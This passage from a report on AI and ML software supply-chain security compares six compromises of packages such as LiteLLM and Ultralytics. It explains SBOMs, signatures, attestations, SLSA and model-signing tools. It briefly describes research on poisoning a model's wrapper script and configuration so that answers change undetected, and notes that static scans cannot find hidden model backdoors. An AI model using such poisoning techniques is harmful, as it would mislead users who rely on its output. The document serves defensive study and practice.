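The number of victims was probably small. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or a little over 200 in 55 minutes. The attackers also sent the stolen data to a free web service that stops recording after 100 requests, and Wiz confirmed that the service captured no more than 50. But a single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud, pipeline and package registry. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advised users to rebuild affected environments and renew any credentials the malware might have reached.

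### The six cases compared

The exposure window in this table is the period when people could download a malicious release from a public registry. "Unclear" means there is no reliable figure or explanation.

| Case | Way in | When the code ran | Exposure window | Downloads | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Attacker registered the name of a PyTorch dependency on PyPI | On import | About 5 days | More than 2,300 | Unclear; PyTorch learned of it on December 30 |
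| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Command hidden in a branch name; later an unrevoked PyPI token | When a program used the library | About 12 hours for the first version, about 1 hour for the next | Unclear | Users |
| xinference, April 2026 | Unclear | On import | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Probably stolen publishing rights | On import | Less than a day | Unclear | Security firms |
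| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unrevoked master key, then stolen GitHub tokens | At any Python start | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI; 2 hours 33 minutes on Docker Hub | About 49,000 from PyPI | Upwind |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Probably stolen publishing rights | At any Python start | At most 55 minutes | Unclear; normally about 41,000 a week | Unclear |

### What the attacks have in common

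In most of these cases, the attacker published under the project's real name by stealing or misusing the right to do so. Checking that a package has the right name and comes from the right account would not have helped against Ultralytics or LiteLLM, and probably not against Lightning or Agent Framework. The torchtriton attack is the exception, because developers could have avoided it by telling pip to get that package only from PyTorch's own index.

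Two of the projects had also failed to revoke a credential they had reason to distrust. Ultralytics left an old PyPI token in place after the first attack, and LiteLLM left its master key in place after publishing it by mistake. Both failures could have been found without a new scanner, by going through the list of exposed keys and testing whether each one still worked.

The malicious releases were available only briefly, especially in 2026. A company that installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 at noon could have lost its keys about 12 hours before its nightly scan. The scan would still be useful because malicious copies can remain on laptops, in caches and in container images long after PyPI has removed the original. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have prevented the theft.

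LiteLLM had much more time to detect the problem. The master key had been exposed for 136 days when the attacker used it, and the malicious release came 11 days later. Monthly checks for exposed keys would have given the project four chances to catch the mistake. During the 11 days, a daily search for unfamiliar scripts in the build pipeline might have caught the attacker. Periodic checks can therefore help software publishers a great deal, even when the same checks would come too late for their users.

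The attackers usually wanted to steal credentials, with the cryptocurrency mining at Ultralytics as the main exception. The LiteLLM attacker tried to use stolen keys to run AI models, and the Lightning malware could use them to publish more malicious packages. Stolen keys can do this much damage, so the Lightning maintainers, LiteLLM and Microsoft all told users to replace every credential the malware might have reached, even without evidence of theft. This can take days for a build pipeline with keys to several clouds and registries.

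It has also become harder to control when malicious code runs. The code in torchtriton ran only if a program imported the package. With LiteLLM and Agent Framework, starting Python for any reason was enough if the package was installed. A team therefore can't rule out an infection by showing that its own code never uses the package, which may have been installed as a dependency of something else. Blocking installation scripts wouldn't have helped either, because the malware in LiteLLM and Agent Framework started after installation.

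### The attacks that nobody noticed

The table includes only attacks that someone found, so it can't show how long a typical malicious release survives. It would include a release that PyPI removed after an hour but omit one that has been on the registry unnoticed for two years. The true average could be much longer than the table suggests.

A well-known attack outside AI was slower. In early 2024, an attacker put a backdoor into xz, a compression tool used by most Linux systems, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. The malicious versions had been public for about five weeks when an engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then, the malicious versions had reached only a few test versions and frequently updated editions of Linux. If the backdoor had not slowed logins, it could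 easily have spread much further.

The attacks in the table were also relatively easy to detect, because they used popular packages on a public registry that several security companies watch closely, and most sent stolen data to an outside address. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could target a single company's private registry or build server, where no outside researcher would see the malicious file. Instead of stealing credentials, they could also make a training library slightly alter a model's behaviour, which none of the six cases involved.

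These six are only some of the known attacks. In May 2026, for example, attackers published a malicious version of the Python library for Mistral AI's models as part of a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. Much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks, such as Wiz, Socket and Sonatype. They have good reason to find and publicise malicious packages, but less reason to count the attacks their products missed. The table is therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often attacks happen.

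## How does an organisation find out what is in its toolchain?

An organisation can only check the components it knows about. If a library is missing from its inventory, nobody looks up the library's flaws, reads its advisories or compares its hash, and the security reports still show no problems. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the holder of a component list should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. That conclusion could be wrong if the list is incomplete.

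Cesarano and Monperrus divide AI software into four layers, which are useful as a guide to where to look:

- data acquisition, which collects, cleans and labels training data;
- model training;
- inference, which runs the finished model as part of a product;
- a shared substrate of containers, build pipelines, monitoring tools and operating systems.

The substrate is the largest layer, with 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code in the 48 reference projects and most of the indirect dependencies. Another team often runs it, so an inventory drawn up by the people who train the models could easily leave much of it out.

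### Lockfiles, scans and download records

The quickest way to make an inventory is to read the files that list a project's dependencies. The most useful is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. A tool can read one in seconds without installing anything. However, a lockfile describes what a machine should contain, so it won't show a package that a researcher added by hand in a notebook. It also usually covers only one language's packages and leaves out the system libraries they rely on.

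Many Python projects have no lockfile and don't specify exact package versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, examined the dependencies of 100 Python projects and found that 74.4% of them had no stated version. In these cases the installer chooses a version at installation, so two machines set up a week apart can end up with different software.

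A second method is to scan container images. The scanner unpacks the image and reads the records that package managers leave. This is valuable because an image may combine several older images with packages from several sources, and no single file lists the result. But a program that someone copied in by hand, or a library compiled into another program, may leave no package record. The scan also misses the part of the GPU driver that is on the host machine.

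A scan of running machines can find the driver and the hand-installed packages. In Python, `pip freeze` lists the packages in one environment with their exact versions. But a laptop may have a dozen environments, and a training container may start and disappear between nightly scans.

The third method is to record what each build downloads. The company makes its machines fetch packages through an internal server, which logs the package, version, hash, time and requesting machine. The log remains after the machine is gone. The log misses anything that was already in the base image or a local cache, and anything that bypassed the server, such as code that a model loader fetched directly from Hugging Face. It also can't prove that a machine installed what it downloaded.

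Some inventory tools install a project's packages in a clean environment and list the result. This gives exact versions, but the installation could run malicious code in a release, so the machine that does this should hold no credentials. Wang and colleagues add that the exact versions can give a false sense of security, because the developers never pinned them and the next installation may differ.

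A company that can afford it should combine these methods and compare the results. If a package appears on a machine but in no lockfile, for example, somebody probably installed it by hand.

### What an SBOM looks like

A software bill of materials (SBOM) puts the inventory into a standard form that programs can read. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX 3.0 has AI and dataset profiles, which are sets of extra fields for describing models and training data. CycloneDX's AI extension, the ML-BOM, adds a component type for models and a "model card" for details such as the task and the training data.

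Here is an invented CycloneDX extract for the fine-tuning job described earlier, with one library and one model. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "name": "fastbatch",
      "version": "2.4.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/fastbatch@2.4.1",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1f04..."}]
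    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "helpdesk-adapter",
      "version": "3",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c07e5a..."}],
      "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
        {"type": "machine-learning-model",
         "name": "example-base-7b", "version": "1.0"}
      ]},
      "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
        "task": "text-generation",
        "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "support-tickets"}]
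      }}
    }
  ]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, combines the registry, name and version so that a scanner can look the library up. The version matters because it narrows the results. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, searched the OSV database for the Python package setuptools. They got two known flaws for the exact version, 77.0.3. Without a version, they got six and could not tell which applied.

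The `ancestors` field in the model's entry names the base model. Without it, the company would not know which adapters to withdraw if it learned that somebody had tampered with the base model.

### The official minimum

CISA and its partner agencies in other countries updated their minimum contents for SBOMs on July 29, 2026. The minimum is now 17 fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash method and dependency relationships. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, with which tool, and whether they made it before, during or after the build.

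The 2021 edition covered only top-level dependencies, while the new one also covers indirect dependencies at every depth. Each new build or release should have its own SBOM. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. None of this is binding by itself, but a customer can ask for it in a contract.

CISA's list applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. It refers to guidance, also voluntary, that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. That guidance groups its suggested contents into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. A model's entry should include a hash and the model's lineage, meaning the models it came from. The infrastructure cluster is particularly relevant to toolchains because it covers firmware, package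 managers, frameworks, runtime environments and tools.

Some of these fields will be difficult to fill in consistently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025. He liked many of the clusters but thought many were hard to measure or even define across organisations. Two companies can easily agree on a file's hash, but they may measure a model's "robustness" in different ways.

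### How accurate are the tools?

SBOM tools do badly on Python, the main language of machine learning. Bhuiyan and colleagues ran four popular tools on 200 Python projects, then installed each project and compared the SBOMs with what pip had installed. The figures are averages across projects.

| Tool | Share of installed packages found | Share of listed packages actually installed | Correct version, among packages found |
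|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub SBOM Tool | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

Even the best tool missed about a third of the packages. Missing packages are the more dangerous error, but false entries also waste time, because staff have to investigate flaws in software they don't have.

Much of the problem comes from the projects. GitHub's SBOMs contained 9,575 Python entries without a version, and in 62% of these cases the project's requirements file didn't include one either. The tools can do much better in other languages. Microsoft's tool found 98.4% of the packages in Java projects, and GitHub's found 86.7% in JavaScript projects, all of which had lockfiles. Adding a lockfile is therefore probably the easiest way to improve a Python inventory.

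*Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane et al., 2026) reached a similar result using small test projects with known contents. When a Python project used a package manager, Syft and Trivy identified the component correctly only if the project gave an exact version, because by default they do not guess versions. All five tools tested missed both a source file copied from another project and a C library that a program in another language called while running. Missing such libraries is a serious gap for ML, where Python packages often rely on compiled C and C++ code.

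The tools also disagree. Wang and colleagues found that pairs of tools agreed on about 10% of Python packages in October 2024 and 8% a year later. On average, a tool's 2025 version agreed with its 2024 version on only 47% of Python packages. A company that updates its SBOM tool could therefore see many components appear in its SBOM or vanish from it, even though its software has not changed. One reason the tools disagree is that official definitions of a "component" conflict. System libraries count under the US executive order that promoted SBOMs, but not under the definition used for the 2021 minimum, according to Reichmann and colleagues.

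An attacker may be able to exploit these weaknesses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes "parser confusion", in which an SBOM tool misreads a project's dependency files. An attacker could write one of these files so that the installer fetches a package the SBOM tool misses.

The Python results don't support CISA's claim that tools have improved so much since 2021 that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate", which it gives as the reason for one of its changes. However, Bhuiyan's and Wang's teams ran the tools on other people's source code. A software maker that creates an SBOM during its own build, from the packages it has just installed, should produce a considerably more accurate one.

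Records for models are even less complete. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every record had a name and version, but only 39% listed any datasets, and just 211 records had a meaningful description. The score measures only whether fields are filled in, so the share of correct information may be lower.

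Better tools may help where a company has the information but not in a standard form. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) describes a generator that collects details from MLflow, an experiment tracker, and writes them in the SPDX AI profile. The paper notes that such tools are still scarce.

### Models with several parents

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing records cannot properly represent how AI models descend from one another. An ordinary program has a definite set of inputs, and repeating the build can confirm them. A model, however, may have several parents. Developers can merge models by averaging their weights, or train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the student depends on both the teacher and the training examples. Attestations, the signed statements that record how a component was built, are mostly designed for components with one parent and a repeatable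 build process. AI bills of materials describe individual models without linking them into a family tree.

In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could produce a full list of those models.

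The argument is somewhat too strong about file formats, because CycloneDX's `ancestors` field can hold several parents, each with ancestors of its own. The larger problem is that developers often leave such fields empty and nobody can make them do otherwise. Cesarano and Monperrus themselves note that companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data secret.

### What inventories often leave out

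An SBOM normally describes a finished product, whereas a toolchain also includes the software used to make it. A compiler, for instance, does not ship with the program it builds, but it can still do harm. In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, a tampered copy of Apple's Xcode put malicious code into the apps that developers built with it. A company that collects SBOMs only for its products could miss all of the following:

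| Component | Why it is easy to miss | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | They are not part of the finished product | Build machines and build logs |
| GPU drivers and firmware | They belong to the host machine, not the Python project | Each GPU machine |
| Build-pipeline actions (reusable steps written by others) | The pipeline fetches them when it runs | Pipeline configuration files |
| Notebook extensions | Researchers install them individually | Laptops and notebook servers |
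| Security scanners | Staff think of them as checks, not as software to check | Pipeline configuration and scanning servers |
| Coding agents and their plug-ins | Each developer chooses them, and they may update themselves | Laptops and agent settings |
| Prompt templates shipped with models | They look like documentation or settings | Every file in the model's folder |

Some inventory tools are also scanners. Trivy, one of the SBOM tools in the studies above, is the scanner that attackers compromised before the first LiteLLM attack, in March 2026.

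Prompt templates can change what users see. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied models that come with a wrapper script, which prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a configuration file, which holds the script's settings. They altered both files so that the wrapper changed the model's answers only when the two files matched. The attack worked with 15 models and is hard to spot by examining either file alone. The weights stayed the same, so a check of their hash would still pass.

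This attack works only if the victim adopts the altered wrapper, and in the researchers' scenario the attacker cannot use it to run arbitrary code. But a standard SBOM could easily miss part of the attack, because CISA's minimum lets SBOM authors leave out non-code files, such as configuration files. Listing every file that comes with a model, along with its hash, would at least reveal later changes.

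### Which machines installed it?

A good test of an inventory is how quickly the company can name every machine that installed a particular malicious release. In the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within hours. A company that took two days to find its affected machines would have replaced those credentials too late.

The company needs to link several records to answer quickly. The SBOM for each container image shows whether the image includes the release, and deployment records show where those images ran. The download log shows which laptops and build jobs fetched the package directly. CISA states that SBOMs significantly shorten the response to a new vulnerability. This is plausible, but CISA gives no measurements.

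The records also have to show what was installed in the past. A laptop that installed October's malicious LiteLLM release at noon and a clean version at three o'clock would look safe in that night's scan, although its keys might already have been stolen. The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks, so a company that deleted its download logs after seven days could not have traced the early installations.

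An organisation can practise tracing a compromised package before an attack. Someone picks an ordinary package and version, asks which machines have had it in the past three months, and records how long the answer takes. They should then inspect a few machines directly, including some the answer left out, because a fast answer is little help if it misses a fifth of the laptops.

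## How can it check where a component came from?

An inventory can be accurate and still list a malicious file under its proper name. To find out whether a file is genuine, a company needs evidence of who made it and what they made it from. The checks below are ordered from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones need more help from the publisher, so a company is often limited to the evidence the publisher provides.

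### Hash pinning

Hash pinning shows that a file is identical to the one a developer recorded earlier, but not that the earlier file was safe. If a developer had added LiteLLM 1.107.0 to a lockfile at noon on October 21, the lockfile would have contained the hash of the malicious file, and every later installation would have passed the check.

Pinning is much better at preventing unwanted updates. A project pinned to version 1.106.2 would not have installed the malicious release. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) recommends pinning container images too, which a company can do by fetching them by digest (the hash of the image) instead of by a label such as "latest".

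Pinning a version without a hash is weaker than pinning it with one. PyPI doesn't let publishers replace a file, but they can add another to an existing version, such as a build for a different platform, and pip may choose the new one. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a July 2026 announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects older versions, but publishers can still add files to a release during its first two weeks.

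### Signatures

A publisher's signature lets a company accept a new version whose hash it has never seen. The company has to assume that it has the right public key and that nobody has stolen the private key. A signature check would detect a file that an attacker altered on a registry or mirror, but not a file signed with a stolen key or malicious code that the publisher signed without noticing.

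Stored keys are also awkward to replace after a break-in. LiteLLM signed its container images with cosign, using a stored key. It replaced the key two days after the October attack, and LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells customers to trust the old key only for images published before version 1.107.0. Customers then needed to know that the new public key was genuine, but LiteLLM distributed it through GitHub, where the attacker had just had owner access. On October 30, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident post, which gave customers a second place to check it.

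Since November 15, LiteLLM has used "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a public service. When a release starts, GitHub confirms which workflow (a script for the build pipeline) is running and which repository it comes from. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that workflow. The pipeline signs the image and discards the key, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. An attacker has no permanent key to steal, and customers check the name of the workflow instead of a public key. However, an attacker who controls the workflow can still obtain a valid certificate.

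### Trusted publishing and attestations

Trusted publishing applies a similar idea to uploads. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish a project. When that workflow runs, PyPI gives it a token that works only for that project and soon expires, so the maintainer doesn't need a permanent one. PyPI (2025) suggests requiring a person to approve each release as well, and notes that registries for Rust, Ruby and JavaScript have adopted similar systems.

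Trusted publishing would have made the first LiteLLM attack, in March 2026, much harder, because the attack relied on an exposed API token. PyPI (2026) reports that LiteLLM and telnyx, another package attacked the same way, have since adopted it.

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a file, but it doesn't give the customer anything to check. A PyPI attestation does, by tying the hash of a package file to the workflow that published it. PyPI verifies the attestation on upload. If a thief uploads a release with a stolen token, the release will have no attestation from the usual workflow, so a customer who requires one would reject the file without waiting for anyone to report it.

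Trusted publishing prevents an attacker from publishing a malicious package with a stolen PyPI password. But a stolen GitHub account may be enough if its owner can change the workflow, as the second LiteLLM attack demonstrated. Some descriptions of trusted publishing overstate the protection. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes this setup for a library called any-llm and concludes that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

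### SLSA levels and in-toto records

A PyPI attestation identifies the workflow that published a file, but it may contain little about how the workflow built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for more detailed provenance. It comes from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security. SLSA provenance covers the build system, the settings and, as far as possible, the source code and other inputs. Above level 0, which has no requirements, there are three build levels:

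| Build level | Requirement | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher provides provenance, signed or not | Forge the provenance |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Interfere with the service from inside a build, for example by reaching its signing key |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from build scripts | Supply malicious source code or change the build script |

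A SLSA level describes the build process, so a level 3 package can still contain malicious code. SLSA also doesn't require a complete list of inputs, so the provenance may omit code that a build script downloads partway through the build.

Most of these records use a format from a project called in-toto. An in-toto statement has a subject (a file's name and hash) and a predicate (the claim about that file). In-toto can also check a chain of steps. A software maker signs a "layout" that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files must pass unchanged from one to the next. For example, a layout might require the files that enter the build to match the files that left code review. If one file differs, verification fails. The check works only if each step's files are recorded accurately and the attacker can't sign a new layout.

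### Reproducible builds

If a build is reproducible, a customer does not have to rely on the publisher's build service, because somebody else can repeat the build in the same environment and compare the two files' hashes. If the hashes match, the released file is what the source code produces, unless an attacker compromised both builds in the same way.

Two builds of the same source code often differ for harmless reasons, such as the build date or the order of files in an archive. OSS Rebuild, a Google project that rebuilds popular packages from PyPI and other registries, removes some of these differences before comparing. A match doesn't show that the source code is safe, and the builds could also match if both builders used the same corrupted compiler.

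### One verification from start to finish

Suppose the company in the fine-tuning example wants to run version 1.108.15 of LiteLLM's container image as its gateway. Its policy, simplified here, contains the identity that LiteLLM's guide tells customers to require:

```text
image:               berriai/litellm, version 1.108.15
release repository:  BerriAI/project-releaser
workflow:            release.yml
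branch:              main
identity issuer:     GitHub Actions
```

The check then works as follows:

1. The company looks up the image on the registry and notes its digest.
2. Cosign fetches the signature and confirms that it covers this digest.
3. Cosign confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate and that the key in the certificate made the signature.
4. Cosign checks the evidence that Rekor logged the signature while the certificate was valid.
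5. Cosign compares the repository, workflow, branch and issuer in the certificate with the policy.
6. If everything matches, the company tests the image and then deploys it by digest, so that nobody can substitute another image under the same label. If anything fails, the company rejects the image.

A company that uses Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, can automate this check with a program called Sigstore Policy Controller, which blocks images that fail it from starting. But the company has to switch the program on for each group of applications and can easily forget one.

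The comparison with the policy is the easiest part to get wrong. Anyone can get a Sigstore certificate for a repository they own, so an attacker's image can pass all the other checks. LiteLLM's guide therefore tells customers to require the exact identity instead of a loose pattern. A pattern that accepted any owner beginning with "Berri" would accept the real owner, "BerriAI", but also "Berri-AI", the imitation name used in the October attack, according to KIberblick.

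Exceptions also weaken a policy. A company that still runs images from before November 15 has to accept LiteLLM's stored key as well as the new identity. An image passes if it matches either one, so anyone who steals the key could still sign an image that passes. LiteLLM tells customers to remove the key once they have replaced the older images.

### Would these checks have stopped LiteLLM 1.107.0?

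LiteLLM already had several of these protections in October. It had introduced signed images and a separate release repository after the March attack. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, by its chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, describes two more: trusted publishing and Docker release labels that nobody can change later. His list of changes did not include SLSA provenance. The October attacker altered the release repository so that the genuine pipeline fetched source code from somewhere else.

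The malicious container images had valid signatures because LiteLLM's pipeline signed them as usual, with the stored key it was still using. They would have passed a customer's check against LiteLLM's public key.

It is less clear whether the PyPI files had attestations, or what any attestations contained. A project can use trusted publishing without producing them. KIberblick reports that the signature and origin looked correct, but it published this the day after the attack and did not quote an attestation. Wang later described how the attacker built and signed the release, but did not mention an attestation.

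GitHub confirms the identity of the workflow that is running, but not of any code the workflow downloads afterwards. An attestation would therefore probably have identified BerriAI/project-releaser, the genuine release repository. A policy that required this repository and its normal workflow would have accepted the malicious release.

A policy specifying the expected source code could have rejected it, but only if the provenance had recorded where that code came from. The provenance would then have listed the imitation repository, and an exact comparison would have caught the extra hyphen. Nothing in the incident reports indicates that LiteLLM published such a record. Even if it had, the attacker controlled the workflow and could have falsified any provenance the workflow generated.

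| Check by the customer | Likely result for 1.107.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an earlier version | Not installed | The lockfile allows only the earlier file |
| Hash copied from PyPI that day | Accepted | PyPI was supplying the malicious file's hash |
| Signature on the container image | Accepted | LiteLLM's pipeline signed it |
| Attestation from the expected release repository and workflow | Accepted, if there was an attestation | The genuine workflow published the file |
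| Attestation from a version of the release workflow that the customer had reviewed | Rejected | The attacker had changed the release repository |
| Provenance with the expected source repository | Rejected, if the record was complete and true | The code came from another repository |
| Comparison with the public source code | Rejected | The release contained changes that were not public |

Singh reports that researchers at the security company SafeDep did make the last comparison, checking the hash of every file in the PyPI source package against LiteLLM's public code. Five files differed from the closest public version. Four had an extra line that also appears in genuine LiteLLM releases. The fifth had the new line `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to copy a folder named "cook" into the finished package. The attacker left that folder, which held the malware, out of the source package,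 so the new line was the only visible trace there, and a tired reviewer might have missed it. Rebuilding the package from the public code would have made the problem more obvious, because the result would not have contained the three malicious files.

But such a comparison would also have raised false alarms. LiteLLM's genuine releases didn't exactly match their public source, because of the extra lines in the four harmless files. The public code labelled v1.107.0 also contained the version number 1.108.0. A customer who required an exact match would have rejected good releases for months and might have switched the check off before October. Publishers who want customers to compare releases with source code need to remove these small differences first.

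A valid signature therefore means that the expected key or workflow signed this exact file. To trust the file, a customer also needs to know that the right people controlled the workflow and that it used the right code, and keyless signing guarantees neither. If an attacker repeated the October attack today, the certificate would probably contain the identity that LiteLLM tells customers to require. LiteLLM would have a better chance of noticing the attack, though, because it could watch the public log for unplanned releases.

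### Why a model's origin is harder to check

Reproducible builds are of little use for trained models, because training rarely repeats exactly. One reason is that computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A GPU adds many numbers at the same time, and the order can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences spread through the weights. PyTorch has settings that make many operations repeatable, but they can slow training down, and they don't guarantee the same result on other hardware or with another PyTorch version. Checking a large model by retraining it would also cost about as much as the original training run.

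Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a signed attestation can still be false. Suppose a supplier signs a statement that it trained a model only on licensed medical texts. The customer can verify that the supplier made the statement about this exact file. But the hash and signature would still be correct if the supplier had lied or an attacker had slipped other data into the training set.

Cesarano and Monperrus note that converting a model to another file format usually gives the same output each time. A company that receives a pickle model and a SafeTensors copy could therefore redo the conversion on an isolated machine and compare the output with the copy it received.

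A company that uses a model only through a provider's online service has no file to hash, and the provider can replace the model without telling anyone.

### Model signing and Sentry

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the tool hashes each one, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Because the signature is a separate file, the method works with any model format. Publishers can sign with a Sigstore identity, their own key or a company certificate. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

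Signing a model once takes little compute compared with training it, but checking the signature every time a machine loads the model can be slow. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the same precision, would take about 19 minutes. That may be acceptable after a download, but not each time a serving engine starts.

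Sentry moves the work to the GPU. Conventional hashing goes through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry divides the model into blocks and hashes many of them at once. It can combine the results in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes pairs of those results, until one hash is left. Or it can use lattice hashing, which adds them up:

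H = h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, h is the function that hashes a block, and "mod q" means that numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach q. If one block changes, the program subtracts its old hash and adds the new one, without rehashing the rest of the model. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the program must hash each block together with its position. Otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing H.

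Gan and Ghodsi report that Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as their processor-based baseline for models and up to 180 times for datasets. These are the best results, so typical gains may be smaller. Sentry can also check data that a program on the main processor would miss because it goes straight from storage to the GPU.

Sentry is designed to detect tampering at any point between signing and loading, whether on a model hub, during a download or on the user's own disk. It assumes that the machines that sign and verify are secure. If an employee altered a signed model on a company server, Sentry would detect the change the next time the model was loaded, but it would not detect sabotage of the training run before the model was signed.

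Sentry can also hash each layer of a model separately, which provides some evidence of how a fine-tuned model was made. If a supplier claims to have changed only the last few layers of a public base model, a customer can confirm that the other layers still match the original. This doesn't show what data the supplier used to train the changed layers.

### Attestations for the whole training process

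*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that each model carry signed claims about its training and release. The training claims cover the datasets, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs. The release claims include the file format, whether the model comes with its own code, security scan results, and the permissions the model needs. The publisher issues the training claims as in-toto attestations signed through Sigstore. Each attestation includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

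Before a model enters a company's training or serving systems, a "promotion gate" checks these claims and scans the files. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity and uses a format that can run code when it loads, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team could convert the model to a safer format, obtain a signature, or load it in an isolated test environment to see whether it tries to contact an outside server.

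This is more realistic than requiring perfect provenance, because the gate is still useful when a model has none. But Tan and colleagues present only a design and a test plan, with no results so far. They plan to measure how many attacks trigger at least one rule, how long the checks take, and how often the gate stops harmless models. The last figure could determine whether the idea is practical. If most models on public hubs lack signed claims, the gate would quarantine most of them, and a busy team would soon start approving exceptions without reading the reasons.

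The gate also can't establish that a training claim is true. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't reliably find a hidden backdoor in a model's behaviour, and signing the claims doesn't solve this. Signed claims do make it easier to hold a supplier responsible, because the supplier can't later deny having signed them. They also help a company find affected models if a dataset turns out to have been poisoned.

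### Who publishes this evidence, and who checks it?

Attestations are becoming more common on PyPI, but most uploads still lack them. According to PyPI's review of 2025, 17% of that year's uploads had an attestation and more than 20% came through trusted publishing. These figures cover all kinds of Python software. Figures for the main ML packages alone are scarce, and a few missing attestations there could matter more than thousands missing from packages that hardly anyone uses.

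Model hubs seem to be further behind. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Schorlemmer and colleagues found that signatures were rare on Hugging Face, PyPI and Docker Hub, and common only on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires them. That research predates both PyPI's attestations and OpenSSF's model-signing tool, but Gan and Ghodsi still wrote in 2025 that existing machine learning systems had no authenticity checks. Their claim is too broad now that NVIDIA signs its models, though it is probably true of most models on public hubs.

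There is little direct evidence of how often customers verify signatures and attestations, but the rate is probably low. pip leaves these checks to the developer, and Nguyen, Le and Babar's findings from public code also suggest a low rate.

Cloud services can make verification harder too. According to LiteLLM's guide, Amazon's cloud does not natively check cosign signatures when it deploys an image. Google's Binary Authorization service can check signatures made with a stored key but not LiteLLM's newer keyless ones. Customers of either service can run cosign in their own build pipeline and have it stop if the check fails.

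## How can it find flaws and malicious code in a component?

A component can pass every check of its origin and still be dangerous. LiteLLM's genuine pipeline signed version 1.107.0, and igraph's maintainers themselves released the versions with the flawed copy of libxml2. To find such problems, a company has to examine the component itself or rely on someone who has. Finding accidental flaws mostly means comparing version numbers with a public list. A new malicious release is not on any list, so a person or a program has to judge the code.

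### Matching an inventory against a list of flaws

A vulnerability scanner takes each name and version in the inventory and looks it up in a database such as OSV. Suppose it finds this invented entry for fastbatch, the library in the SBOM example:

```text
package:     fastbatch (PyPI)
introduced:  2.0.0
fixed:       2.4.3
```

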